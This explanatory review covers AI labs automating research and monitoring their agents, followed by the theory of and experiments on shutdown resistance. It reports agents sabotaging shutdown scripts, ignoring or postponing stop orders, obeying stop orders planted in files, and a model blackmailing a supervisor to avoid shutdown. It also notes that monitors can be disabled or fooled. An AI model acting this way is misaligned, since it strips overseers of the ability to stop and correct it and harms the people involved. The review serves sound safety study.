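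The product is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. When efficiency improves by 1%, the next improvement needs 1% more research effort. Better models supply about 0.6 percentage points of that, and people and chips have to supply the rest. If productivity had risen 15% per point, it would have grown more than ninefold over the 16 points.

Some inputs probably make the feedback look too strong. The fourfold gain is self-reported and likely too high, and it applies to people's work, while much of the cost of research goes into computers. The feedback could also look too weak because the 9% is an average over more than a year. If productivity rose by only 30% over the first eight points and the rest of the fourfold gain came with the last eight, the recent return would be 15% per point, which is at the threshold.

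The estimate of past progress matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. If that figure is right and research effort grew as they assume, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the 9%. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. No company publishes what it spends on this, so outsiders can't resolve the question.

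The calculation is more useful as a list of what to measure than as evidence that feedback is weak. Cunningham and colleagues call it very rough and think the returns are rising.

Even if the product exceeded one, the acceleration might soon end. Agents that speed up only one part of training are eventually limited by the parts they can't improve, and some parts have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. Experiments also need computing power, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power on them in 2024. They think progress is more likely to accelerate first in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics, than in AI abilities generally.

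### Whether oversight keeps up

Anthropic publishes some figures on how it monitors its research agents. According to Mint, about 30,000 of them were at work at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for another automatic check, and about 50 of those reach a person.

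These numbers show how much checking Anthropic does, not how much its monitors miss. The blocking rate would be low if the agents behaved well, but also if the monitor were poor. A better test would be to plant harmful actions and measure the share that the monitors catch, repeating this with each new model. METR's review of several AI companies found that monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

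Anthropic also reports that safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research in one week of July, and 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research. How much a company needs to spend on safety depends on how fast its models improve, so it can increase that spending and still fall behind.

Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which suggests that oversight still slows the work down. In the 40-hour project, checking is part of the eight hours that limit the speed-up. The company can shorten them by hiring more reviewers, checking less, or letting AI do the checking. The commercial reason to speed up research is therefore also a reason to reduce the human share of oversight. Anthropic already has Claude review proposed changes to its code, but estimates that Claude would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

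Nobody seems to publish the most direct measurements of whether oversight falls behind, such as the share of important changes that a person has read and understood, or how long reviewers have before the next model goes into training. Without them, the premise that it does rests mainly on reasoning about incentives and on the companies' own warnings. OpenAI writes that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace with capabilities. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown at about the same time.

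Restricting one model may not slow research much. When OpenAI tightened security around GPT-6 Astra in August, the computing power used for one kind of training for models of that class fell 59% within a week. Researchers' shift to other models offset about 85% of the drop.

Outsiders may soon be able to check some of the companies' figures. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

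### Which scenarios need a research agent

Tests of research ability bear mainly on the scenario in which AI research outruns oversight. RE-Bench and Anthropic's training-code task measure how well agents carry out experiments with a fixed goal. Kirgis and colleagues also test whether agents can choose and redirect experiments. The automation figures measure how much work a company has already handed over to AI. This also matters for a rogue deployment, which starts from the access research agents have. Replication outside a company, cyberattacks and overreach don't require an agent that can do AI research.

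In the research scenario, agents must do much of the work, but not all of it. Even if people choose the research directions, agents may produce more than anyone can review. Oversight can also fail without a self-sustaining acceleration of research.

A low score on open-ended research is evidence that an agent could not run a research programme alone, but not that it can't speed research up, because a person can supply the missing judgement. Companies that set thresholds for research automation therefore need to measure the pace of research as well as the agent's skill.

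A high score shows that agents could take over more AI research. The remaining bottlenecks determine whether progress then accelerates. The risk that people lose control depends on how the company uses the time it saves. For example, it could use the same agents to find flaws in its models, if it can check their findings.

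## Shutdown resistance: what it means and the argument from it to catastrophe

If a company's research agents go wrong, it can still switch them off, provided they stop when told to. A natural objection to the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe is likewise that somebody can turn off a system that misbehaves. Philosophers and computer scientists were asking whether a capable agent would let people turn it off, years before anyone could test this.

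Shutdown resistance means acting to prevent, delay or undo an authorised shutdown. It is narrower than shutdown non-compliance, which means failing to stop when told to, for any reason. For example, an agent that has lost its connection and never receives the order is non-compliant but isn't resisting.

### One act, five causes

Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records from an old database to a new one. When half the records have arrived, an administrator messages it, "Stop now". The agent copies another batch.

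The agent may be finishing its current step. A half-written batch could leave customers with an order but no address, so the agent completes the batch and then stops. Most administrators would want this, but not if the agent treated the whole migration as one step.

The agent may doubt who sent the order to stop. Attackers hide instructions in files and web pages that agents read, so if the agent obeyed every message to stop, any attacker could halt the migration.

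An agent may misread an order to stop, for instance by taking it to apply only to the table it is copying. In a test in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a message told agents that they had used 95% of their budget and must cease all activity. The model Kimi K3 responded that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

The agent may also understand the order and accept that it is genuine, but carry on because it puts the migration first. Or it may value its own survival, in which case it would try to keep running even with no records left to copy.

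| Cause | Is it resistance? | What should make the agent stop |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the current step | No, if the step is short | The end of the batch |
| Doubting who sent the order | No | A signature that the agent can check |
| Misreading the order | No | A plainer order |
| Putting the task first | Yes | News that another agent will finish the migration |
| Valuing its own survival | Yes | Perhaps a promise to switch it back on later |

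An agent's explanation of why it carried on is weak evidence of its motivation. Biyani and colleagues sort these explanations into categories such as suspicion of the request and wanting to finish, but caution that the labels don't establish the underlying motivation. Testers can learn more by changing one feature of the scenario and comparing how often the agent carries on. If it does so in 30 of 100 runs after an unsigned order but in only 4 of 100 after a signed one that it has checked, doubt about the sender probably explains most of the failures.

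Testers also have to decide what counts as stopping. *Human Control* (2023), a formal treatment of the problem, separates an agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which includes stopping any sub-agents. If the migration agent closes its own session but leaves a helper copying records, it has obeyed the order without stopping the work.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, use "corrigible" for an agent that cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They set four minimum conditions:

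1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates other agents.

They then study a much smaller problem, an agent with a shutdown button, and find that even this is hard. The difficulty lies in how much the agent should gain from shutting down. Suppose it gets 10 points for its work if nobody presses the button, and c points for shutting down if somebody does. A press has a 50% chance. At a cost of one point from its work, the agent can mislead the programmers, which cuts the chance to 10%, or alarm them, which raises it to 90%. Its expected scores are:

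- Leave the programmers alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c
- Mislead them: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c
- Alarm them: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c

The agent gains by misleading them if c is below 7.75, and by alarming them if c is above 10.25. Setting c at 10 makes the agent indifferent to the button and removes both incentives. But the safe range shrinks as the agent loses fewer points by manipulating them. If it loses only a tenth of a point, c has to be between about 9.78 and 10.03. An indifferent agent also has no reason to repair a broken button. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements.

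They also doubt that penalties for deception would work, since an agent that gains from misleading people has reason to look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They would rather build an agent that never has that incentive.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, states the task more briefly. The agent must:

1. shut down when someone presses the shutdown button,
2. not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
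3. otherwise pursue its goals competently.

If agents weren't required to be competent, one that did nothing would pass. Thornley worries that if safe agents are useless, developers will build useful agents that nobody can shut down.

Researchers disagree about whether an agent should be free to cause its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues fear that an agent that wanted to shut down might do harm on purpose to make people press its shutdown button. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) consider that problem less serious. They see an advantage in such agents, because one that worked out how to escape human control would switch itself off instead of harming anyone.

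### The argument from instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off unless its designers take special precautions. He later condensed the reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016): a robot can't play chess while it is off, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on. This reasoning does not require the robot to fear death or have a survival instinct.

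The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means, including self-preservation, help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, breaks the resulting argument into the first three premises below. He argues that it also needs the fourth to support fears of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. Even if all four premises hold, the agent would still have to succeed and then do the damage.

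1. For a wide range of goals and situations, staying on makes an agent more likely to achieve its goal.
2. Agents with such goals are therefore likely to try to stay on.
3. They are therefore likely to resist shutdown.
4. They do so even in situations where their actions would lead to catastrophe.
5. Their resistance succeeds.
6. What they do next causes the catastrophe.

Breaking any of these links blocks this route, but it doesn't prevent a passive loss of control, in which nobody orders a shutdown.

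Most conceivable goals may favour staying on, but that doesn't by itself show that agents are likely to avoid shutdown, because developers don't pick an agent's goals at random from all conceivable ones. Thorstad examines a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar that comes close to assuming they do. The theorem treats every set of goals that fits the agent's behaviour in training as equally likely, however differently those goals would make it behave in new situations. If an agent in a new situation can either shut down or move to one of nine states to which it can keep returning, each set of goals that favours shutdown has nine equally likely counterparts that don't. A sufficiently patient agent then has at most about a one in ten chance of favouring shutdown.

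Thorstad replies that trained models generalise, so a model that has learned not to steal will not take an unattended albino snake, even if no such case appeared in its training. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues, arguing that we can infer little about how an agent will behave from what would happen under most rearrangements of its values.

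Both objections weaken the counting argument, but they don't settle what agents have learned about stopping. A model that was rewarded many thousands of times for finishing tasks, and hardly ever for breaking them off, could generalise towards continuing when it should stop. Thorstad accepts that training with more shutdown requests might improve safety. Decision theory also gives the case for convergence some support. Gallow (2025), in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even randomly chosen desires would bias a rational agent towards leaving less to chance and towards preserving its desires. The second bias gives the agent some reason to avoid retraining.

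### Thornley's theorems

Thornley avoids counting goals by starting from what a given agent prefers. His agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice changes only the probability of a press, not what follows in either case. His first theorem rests on six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what other options it has.
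- It thinks at least one step ahead and takes its own next choice into account.
- It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only what comes of it.
- It does not mind if probability shifts between outcomes that it ranks equally.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better.

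Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what happens if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to keep it unpressed, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to get it pressed.

Suppose the migration agent assigns a value of 10 to finishing and 4 to shutting down. If it leaves the button alone, the chance of a press is 50% and its expected value is 7. Cutting the chance to 10% raises the expected value to 9.4, so the agent interferes. It would also interfere if finishing had a value of only 4.01, or if it could reduce the chance by only one percentage point, because tampering carries no penalty in this setting.

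Two further theorems make the result harder to avoid. In Thornley's example, an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short or a long run, which gives 36 pairs of one short run and one long. If the agent can compare any two prospects, even if it ranks them as equal, and prefers more facts among runs of the same length, it can be indifferent in at most six of the pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence the button. His last theorem covers cases where influencing the button means giving up facts. An agent patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first would give up all 50 to prevent a shutdown at the second step.

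Thornley uses the theorems to look for solutions, since an agent that leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the assumptions. In one approach, he gives the agent no preference between runs of different lengths. Thorstad describes experiments in which Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents this way to collect coins in a grid. The agents do as well as possible in a run of any given length but choose the length at random.

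Thorstad calls the lost performance a safety tax. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields a thousand, such an agent still picks the short run half the time. This tax applies only where the agent itself can prolong its run. A company that wants the thousand coins could decide to keep the agent running, and many would rather make that decision themselves.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot wants what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

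Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot gives the action an 80% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 20% chance of being worth −20:

- Act at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait for a person who never makes mistakes: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is worth twice as much as acting because the person blocks the action only when it would harm her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with this aim never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and does better whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

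People do make mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever kind of action she faces, waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

This falls to 4 when e is one third. If she errs more often than that, the robot does better by acting without asking. The threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 8.5, and waiting is worth less than that once her error rate passes 9.5%. A completely certain robot should not defer to anyone who ever makes mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also finds that a robot too certain of what an irrational person wants has less incentive to let her switch it off.

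A constant error rate is a simplification. In the original model, she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and allows an action worth U with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U / β))

where a larger β means more erratic choices. With β at 10, she allows the good action 73% of the time and the harmful one 12% of the time, so waiting is worth 5.4. With β at 20, the figures are 62% and 27%. Waiting is then worth 3.9, slightly less than acting. Ignoring her can even be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

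The game is consistent with Thornley's theorem because it breaks one of his conditions, that the agent can change only the chance of a press. In the game, the robot's choice also changes the outcome it can expect when nobody switches it off. If the robot disables its switch, the person can't use it whether the action is good or bad. If it leaves the switch alone and the person doesn't use it, she has probably judged the action to be good. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) connects the two approaches by treating the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game, in which an agent helps a person without knowing exactly what she wants.

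However, the game shows how a well-designed agent would reason, not how existing language models do. Soares and colleagues had already argued that an agent uncertain about its goals may still resist being stopped if programmers make a mistake in how it resolves that uncertainty. For example, if they tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, it may investigate which drugs work best and resist anyone who tries to stop it from administering them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot learns about the person's wishes only from her use of the switch. A robot with other sources of information about her wishes might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

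### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad accepts that some AI systems may resist shutdown in some situations. But he denies that existing arguments show that it is hard to build a competent agent that would stop before causing an existential catastrophe.

He first objects that an agent can have several goals, including respect for human preferences and welfare. Staying on might help the migration but conflict with what the administrator wants. Whether the agent resists depends on how much weight it gives each goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis does not specify those weights.

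He makes a similar point against Thornley using his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when asked. A shutdown request can likewise change what an agent wants to do, because the request is evidence that something may be badly wrong and because an agent that cares about human preferences would object to defying it. Such an agent would no longer be indifferent to tampering with the shutdown button.

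Thornley's 2024 paper offers a partial reply. He argues that developers could not be confident that a trained aversion to tampering was broad enough. An agent that learned not to block the button might still hide its behaviour, make threats, build a decoy button, or get another agent to interfere. The aversion might also be too weak. If it outweighs a gain of 50 points, it will prevent tampering during a migration worth 10 points, but not when the agent discovers an opportunity worth 100.

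Thorstad answers that developers need to train this specific aversion only if agents are otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop. But today's developers also rely on training to make a model care about people, so Thornley's doubts about breadth and strength apply to that care too. The off-switch game also suggests that a request to stop is evidence of danger only to an agent that trusts the judgement of the person making it. An agent that thinks the administrator is usually wrong could therefore care about her welfare and still ignore her.

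Thorstad's second objection is that resisting shutdown in some situations does not imply resisting it when a catastrophe is at stake. Most goals would suffer in a catastrophe, including many unrelated to human welfare, so an agent may have its own reason to accept shutdown in that case. Thorstad notes that the leading experiment on shutdown resistance involved no significant harm.

The best reply is that the agent may not see the catastrophe coming. In a rogue deployment, the company might discover the copies while they are only using computers without permission. An agent that resists at that point is protecting what looks like a small gain, but if it succeeds, people could be unable to stop it later. Low-stakes resistance can therefore contribute to a catastrophe if the agent continues to overlook the danger or rejects later warnings. The theorems don't show that this is likely, so anyone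 making this reply needs another argument for it.

### What a test would have to show

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on helps with many goals | Agents achieve more by staying on in many kinds of task | One task that shutdown is designed to ruin |
| Agents try to stay on for that reason | Resistance falls when another agent will finish the task | A high rate of resistance with nothing to compare it with |
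| They resist shutdown | An agent checks the order, restates it correctly and acts against it | An agent ignores an unsigned or ambiguous message |
| They resist even when catastrophe is at stake | An agent resists after a clear warning of severe harm | Resistance during a harmless coding task |
| Resistance succeeds | An agent stays on despite real safeguards and people trying to stop it | An agent edits an unprotected shutdown script |
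| The agent then causes a catastrophe | Capability evaluations of the remaining steps | Any test that ends when the agent avoids shutdown |

The second row distinguishes an agent that resists shutdown to finish its task from one that resists to keep itself running. If the migration agent resists in 30 of 100 runs when shutdown would leave the records half copied, but in only 3 of 100 when a replacement is ready to take over, it is mostly resisting to get the task finished. The company could then reduce resistance by arranging a handover. If the agent still resists in 30 of 100 runs with a replacement ready, the company needs a different explanation and probably different training.

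The premise about catastrophe is the hardest to test, because testers can only simulate the harm. They could keep the shutdown order and the task the same while making the simulated harm more severe in stages, from a delayed newsletter to lost customer records to a failure of hospital equipment. If resistance fell as the harm grew, that would support Thorstad's second objection. If resistance stayed level, the agent might be indifferent to the harm, or it might have realised that the harm was simulated. Testers would need to know whether the agent believed the harm was real before they could count level resistance as evidence against the objection.

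## Experiments on whether models resist shutdown

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether agents sabotage a shutdown script, ignore an order to stop in the middle of a job, or deceive and blackmail people to prevent a shutdown. They measured rates from zero to almost 100%. Much of this variation comes from how the instructions were worded. Stronger wording cut one model's rate from 67% to 2%, so a rate is hard to interpret without the prompt.

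### Maths problems and a shutdown script

Palisade ran the best-known experiment on shutdown resistance. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) describes more than 100,000 trials with 13 models.

The agent works in a sandbox with a command line, where it must solve a list of simple maths problems, fetching each one with a command, and submit the answers at the end. Partway through, a message warns that the next fetch will run a script that shuts the machine down. Complying means fetching the next problem anyway, so the agent never submits its answers. An agent that resists may rewrite the script or remove the permission to run it, then continue with the problems. The test counts only successful interference as resistance, so an agent that reads the script and leaves it alone has complied.

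The researchers varied what they told the agent about shutdown beforehand. In some prompts they did not mention it, in some they asked the agent to allow it, and in the strongest they told the agent that allowing it took priority over every other instruction. They also tested the instruction in both the user's message and the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of runs (95% confidence interval 96 to 98%) despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which surprised the researchers.

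Thorstad gives rates for the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, they resisted in 88 to 95% of runs. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the message added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% when the message gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". The 97% figure is higher than any of these, probably because it comes from runs with the instruction in the system prompt.

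Thorstad concludes that the problem lies largely with one model out of thirteen, and that the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is fair for the runs in which the user's message asked the model to allow a shutdown. But o3 and GPT-5 also interfered most of the time without that request, and most users would not think to make it. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since the models had a task and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. However, a person interrupted in the middle of a task might ask for more time, but would not normally disable the mechanism used to stop them.

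### Unclear instructions or a wish to survive

Rajamanoharan and Nanda argue in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a wish to survive. The model has one order to solve the problems and another to allow the shutdown, and it can't tell which matters more. They built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times in each of several conditions:

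| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown message may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly outranks everything else, and the model should keep fetching tasks | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after it is wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown order comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

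The measure is stricter than Palisade's because it counts any action other than fetching the next problem as a failure, even an attempt to submit the answers early. The 7% in the first row therefore doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the script in the other 93% of runs. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. Zero failures in 1,000 independent runs are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work in other settings.

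Gemini's written reasoning supports their explanation. Whenever the model failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote that it had to complete its main task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those failures, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The researchers compare this to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game early may reasonably suspect that the puzzle is to get the key anyway.

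The last row of the table is the most direct evidence against a drive to survive for its own sake. A model with that drive would have as much reason to resist shutdown after submitting its answers as before.

Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed a survival drive, and agreed that the models mostly resist in order to finish the task. But they disputed how much the clarified prompts show. Their own version of the "takes priority" instruction did not eliminate resistance in every model, and there are so many possible prompts that somebody who searches long enough can find one that removes almost any behaviour. They added that they had found the resistance on about their second attempt. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts.

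Palisade also looked for signs of a survival motive. It told models that the machine held the only copy of them and that they would never run again, and resistance rose in all the models it tested this way. Palisade suspected the models recognised this warning as fiction. Google DeepMind's warning about replacement had no effect once the priority was clear. Current models may therefore have a preference for staying on that is weak enough for a plain instruction to override.

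A participant in a one-week project sprint at BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation, repeated both experiments using Palisade's code. With Palisade's instruction in the system prompt, o4-mini interfered in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with the 23.4% Palisade reported for the same condition. That gap is near the limit of what chance would produce in a sample of that size. With prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's, o4-mini complied in all 100 runs. The replication confirms, for this one model, that the behaviour is real and that changing the prompt's wording can remove it.

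A critic commenting on Google DeepMind's write-up objected that "ambiguity" is the wrong word for what happened. He argued that the model worked out that staying on would help with its task and acted on that, and that explicit instructions merely outweighed this reasoning. The reply distinguished a narrow form of instrumental convergence, where an agent resists shutdown because it would stop the agent from finishing its current task, from a general form, where training has given the agent a lasting tendency to preserve itself whatever its task. Both sides accepted that the experiments show the narrow form but don't establish the general one.

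They disagreed about how dangerous the narrow form is. The critic thought it leads to much the same risk, since an agent can rediscover the usefulness of staying on with each new task, like Omohundro's chess robot. The defence was that if an agent's goals come from its instructions, people can also put limits there, including a rule that shutdown always comes first. This works only if developers foresee which limits they need. The critic expected that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would not have stopped the resistance, and that the prompt had to mention shutdown. An experiment could settle this by giving agents only the general instruction and measuring whether they still interfere with shutdown.

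### Interrupting agents at work

A single puzzle about maths problems can't show how agents behave when somebody interrupts ordinary work. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani and colleagues present a method that turns any record of an agent at work into a shutdown test:

1. Record an agent working on a task, or take an existing recording.
2. Cut the record off at some point.
3. Insert an order to stop, and show the shortened record to the model under test.
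4. Note whether the model stops, postpones the shutdown, refuses it, or simply carries on with the task.

Before deciding, the model can check whether the order is genuine. Its instructions identify the trusted operator by a cryptographic key, and a separate program checks the order's signature on request. Stopping without checking also counts as compliance.

The experiment used 50 records from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified, a version of the software engineering benchmark; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of hard command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with coding agents. Seven models were tested on each record with six orders at ten positions, for a total of 63,000 tests. The orders were a plain request to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production incident, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, and a warning that the agent had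 nearly used up its token budget.

The models failed to comply least often on SWE-bench Verified (0.8% of tests), more often on SWE-chat (1.4%) and most often on Terminal-Bench 2 (3.6%):

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
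| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0% |

A good result in one setting doesn't guarantee a good result in another. Qwen's rate is 13 times as high on Terminal-Bench as on SWE-bench, although part of the difference may come from how each test delivers the order and scores the reply. The wording of the order also matters. In the SWE-chat sessions, Qwen ignored 18.2% of plain requests to stop, and Kimi K3 ignored 7.4% of orders that cited a production incident.

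The order saying that the task had been cancelled produced the lowest resistance rate in all three sources. That fits the explanation that agents resist mostly to get the job done, since a cancelled task no longer needs finishing. Giving the order later had mixed effects. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.6% when the order came near the start of the record to 6.1% when it came near the end, and across the models, claims that the work was nearly finished were more common with the later order. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it was less suspicious of the later order.

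### Genuine orders and planted ones

Agents also have to ignore orders to stop that an attacker has planted in the material they read. Before they added the signature check, Biyani and colleagues tested how models treat genuine and planted orders on Terminal-Bench. They gave the models unsigned orders to stop, and separately planted an order in data files, code and query results that the agent reads during its task:

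| Model | Unsigned orders not obeyed | Planted orders obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

The models that ignored the most genuine unsigned orders were mostly the least likely to obey planted ones. A test with only genuine orders would therefore favor agents that also obey planted orders. Only DeepSeek had fairly low rates of both ignoring genuine orders and obeying planted ones. The test included only 32 planted orders, 20 of them in code files, so the ranking could change with a larger sample.

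Claude Fable 5's failures on Terminal-Bench dropped from 23.0% to 0% when the signature check was available, and Qwen's dropped from 47.5% to 11.7%. This suggests that much of what looked like resistance was doubt about the sender. But the instructions now also named a trusted operator, and every order now carried a note saying that it was signed and that the agent could verify it. An agent may have trusted the note without checking the signature.

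The study also did not plant forged orders once the check was available. An attacker could copy the note and claim that his order was signed. Researchers still need to test whether agents check such a claim or just believe it, because only an agent that checks can obey its operator without also obeying attackers.

### Reasons for carrying on

Some agents confirmed that the order was genuine and still didn't comply, so doubt about the sender can't explain their failures. These cases account for 60.8% of the failures on SWE-chat, 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench, or roughly 300 of the 63,000 tests. In one of them, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it.

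A second AI model sorted the agents' explanations for all failures into categories:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order seems suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Accepts the order but picks the command for postponing | 1.8% | 0.0% | 18.5% |
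| Reads the order as a deadline | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| No reason given | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| Other | 7.8% | 9.3% | 17.1% |

An agent that knowingly puts its task above an order to stop meets the definition of shutdown resistance. Multiplying the share of failures that were explicit cases of this by the overall failure rate gives about 0.1% of all tests on SWE-bench, 0.8% on Terminal-Bench and 0.4% on SWE-chat. The true rates could be higher, because many agents carried on without giving a reason. Some failures on SWE-chat are probably not resistance, since the agent agreed to stop but chose the wrong command.

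The table has no category for agents that wanted to keep running for their own sake. Any such explanation would have been counted under "other", so the table can't show whether survival played a part. A useful follow-up would be to read the "other" cases and count those that involve survival.

In most failures on the two benchmarks, agents kept issuing commands for the task without openly postponing or rejecting the shutdown, so a company that watches only for open refusals would miss them. On SWE-chat, by contrast, 70.5% of failures were explicit.

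Every test began from a recorded history, which could come from a different model than the one being tested. On the two benchmarks, the researchers recorded the commands the models proposed but did not run them. On SWE-chat, the models worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but a filter blocked their task commands. The results show only what a model tries to do next after an order to stop. In a live run, an agent that wrote one more command might have stopped after a second order, and one that agreed to stop might have left another process running.

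Replaying records also lets researchers test the same moment with many different orders, and it makes the test look more like real work. AI judges gave the SWE-chat transcripts an average probability of 0.79 of being tests, close to the 0.81 they gave a set of genuine transcripts. The benchmark transcripts averaged about 0.95 or more.

### Blackmail before the order arrives

An agent in *ShutdownMod* can't influence whether anyone orders a shutdown. If it talked its operator out of giving the order, it would count as fully compliant. In 2025, Lynch and colleagues tested this kind of prevention in a fictional company. As Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 could infer from emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

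In related scenarios, models decided in their reasoning to let a person die by doing nothing, according to *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a critical essay on these experiments. Some used blackmail when the threat of replacement was the only pressure on them, a possible sign of a motive beyond the assigned task. Explicit safety warnings in the prompt did not stop the behaviour, so Anthropic concluded that instructions were not a reliable way to prevent it.

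According to Kahn (2026), *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, researchers at Google DeepMind later found that the earlier blackmail results came largely from prompts that stressed how important the assigned goal was. Without such language, scheming and sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing. The researchers added that businesses almost never use such language in practice.

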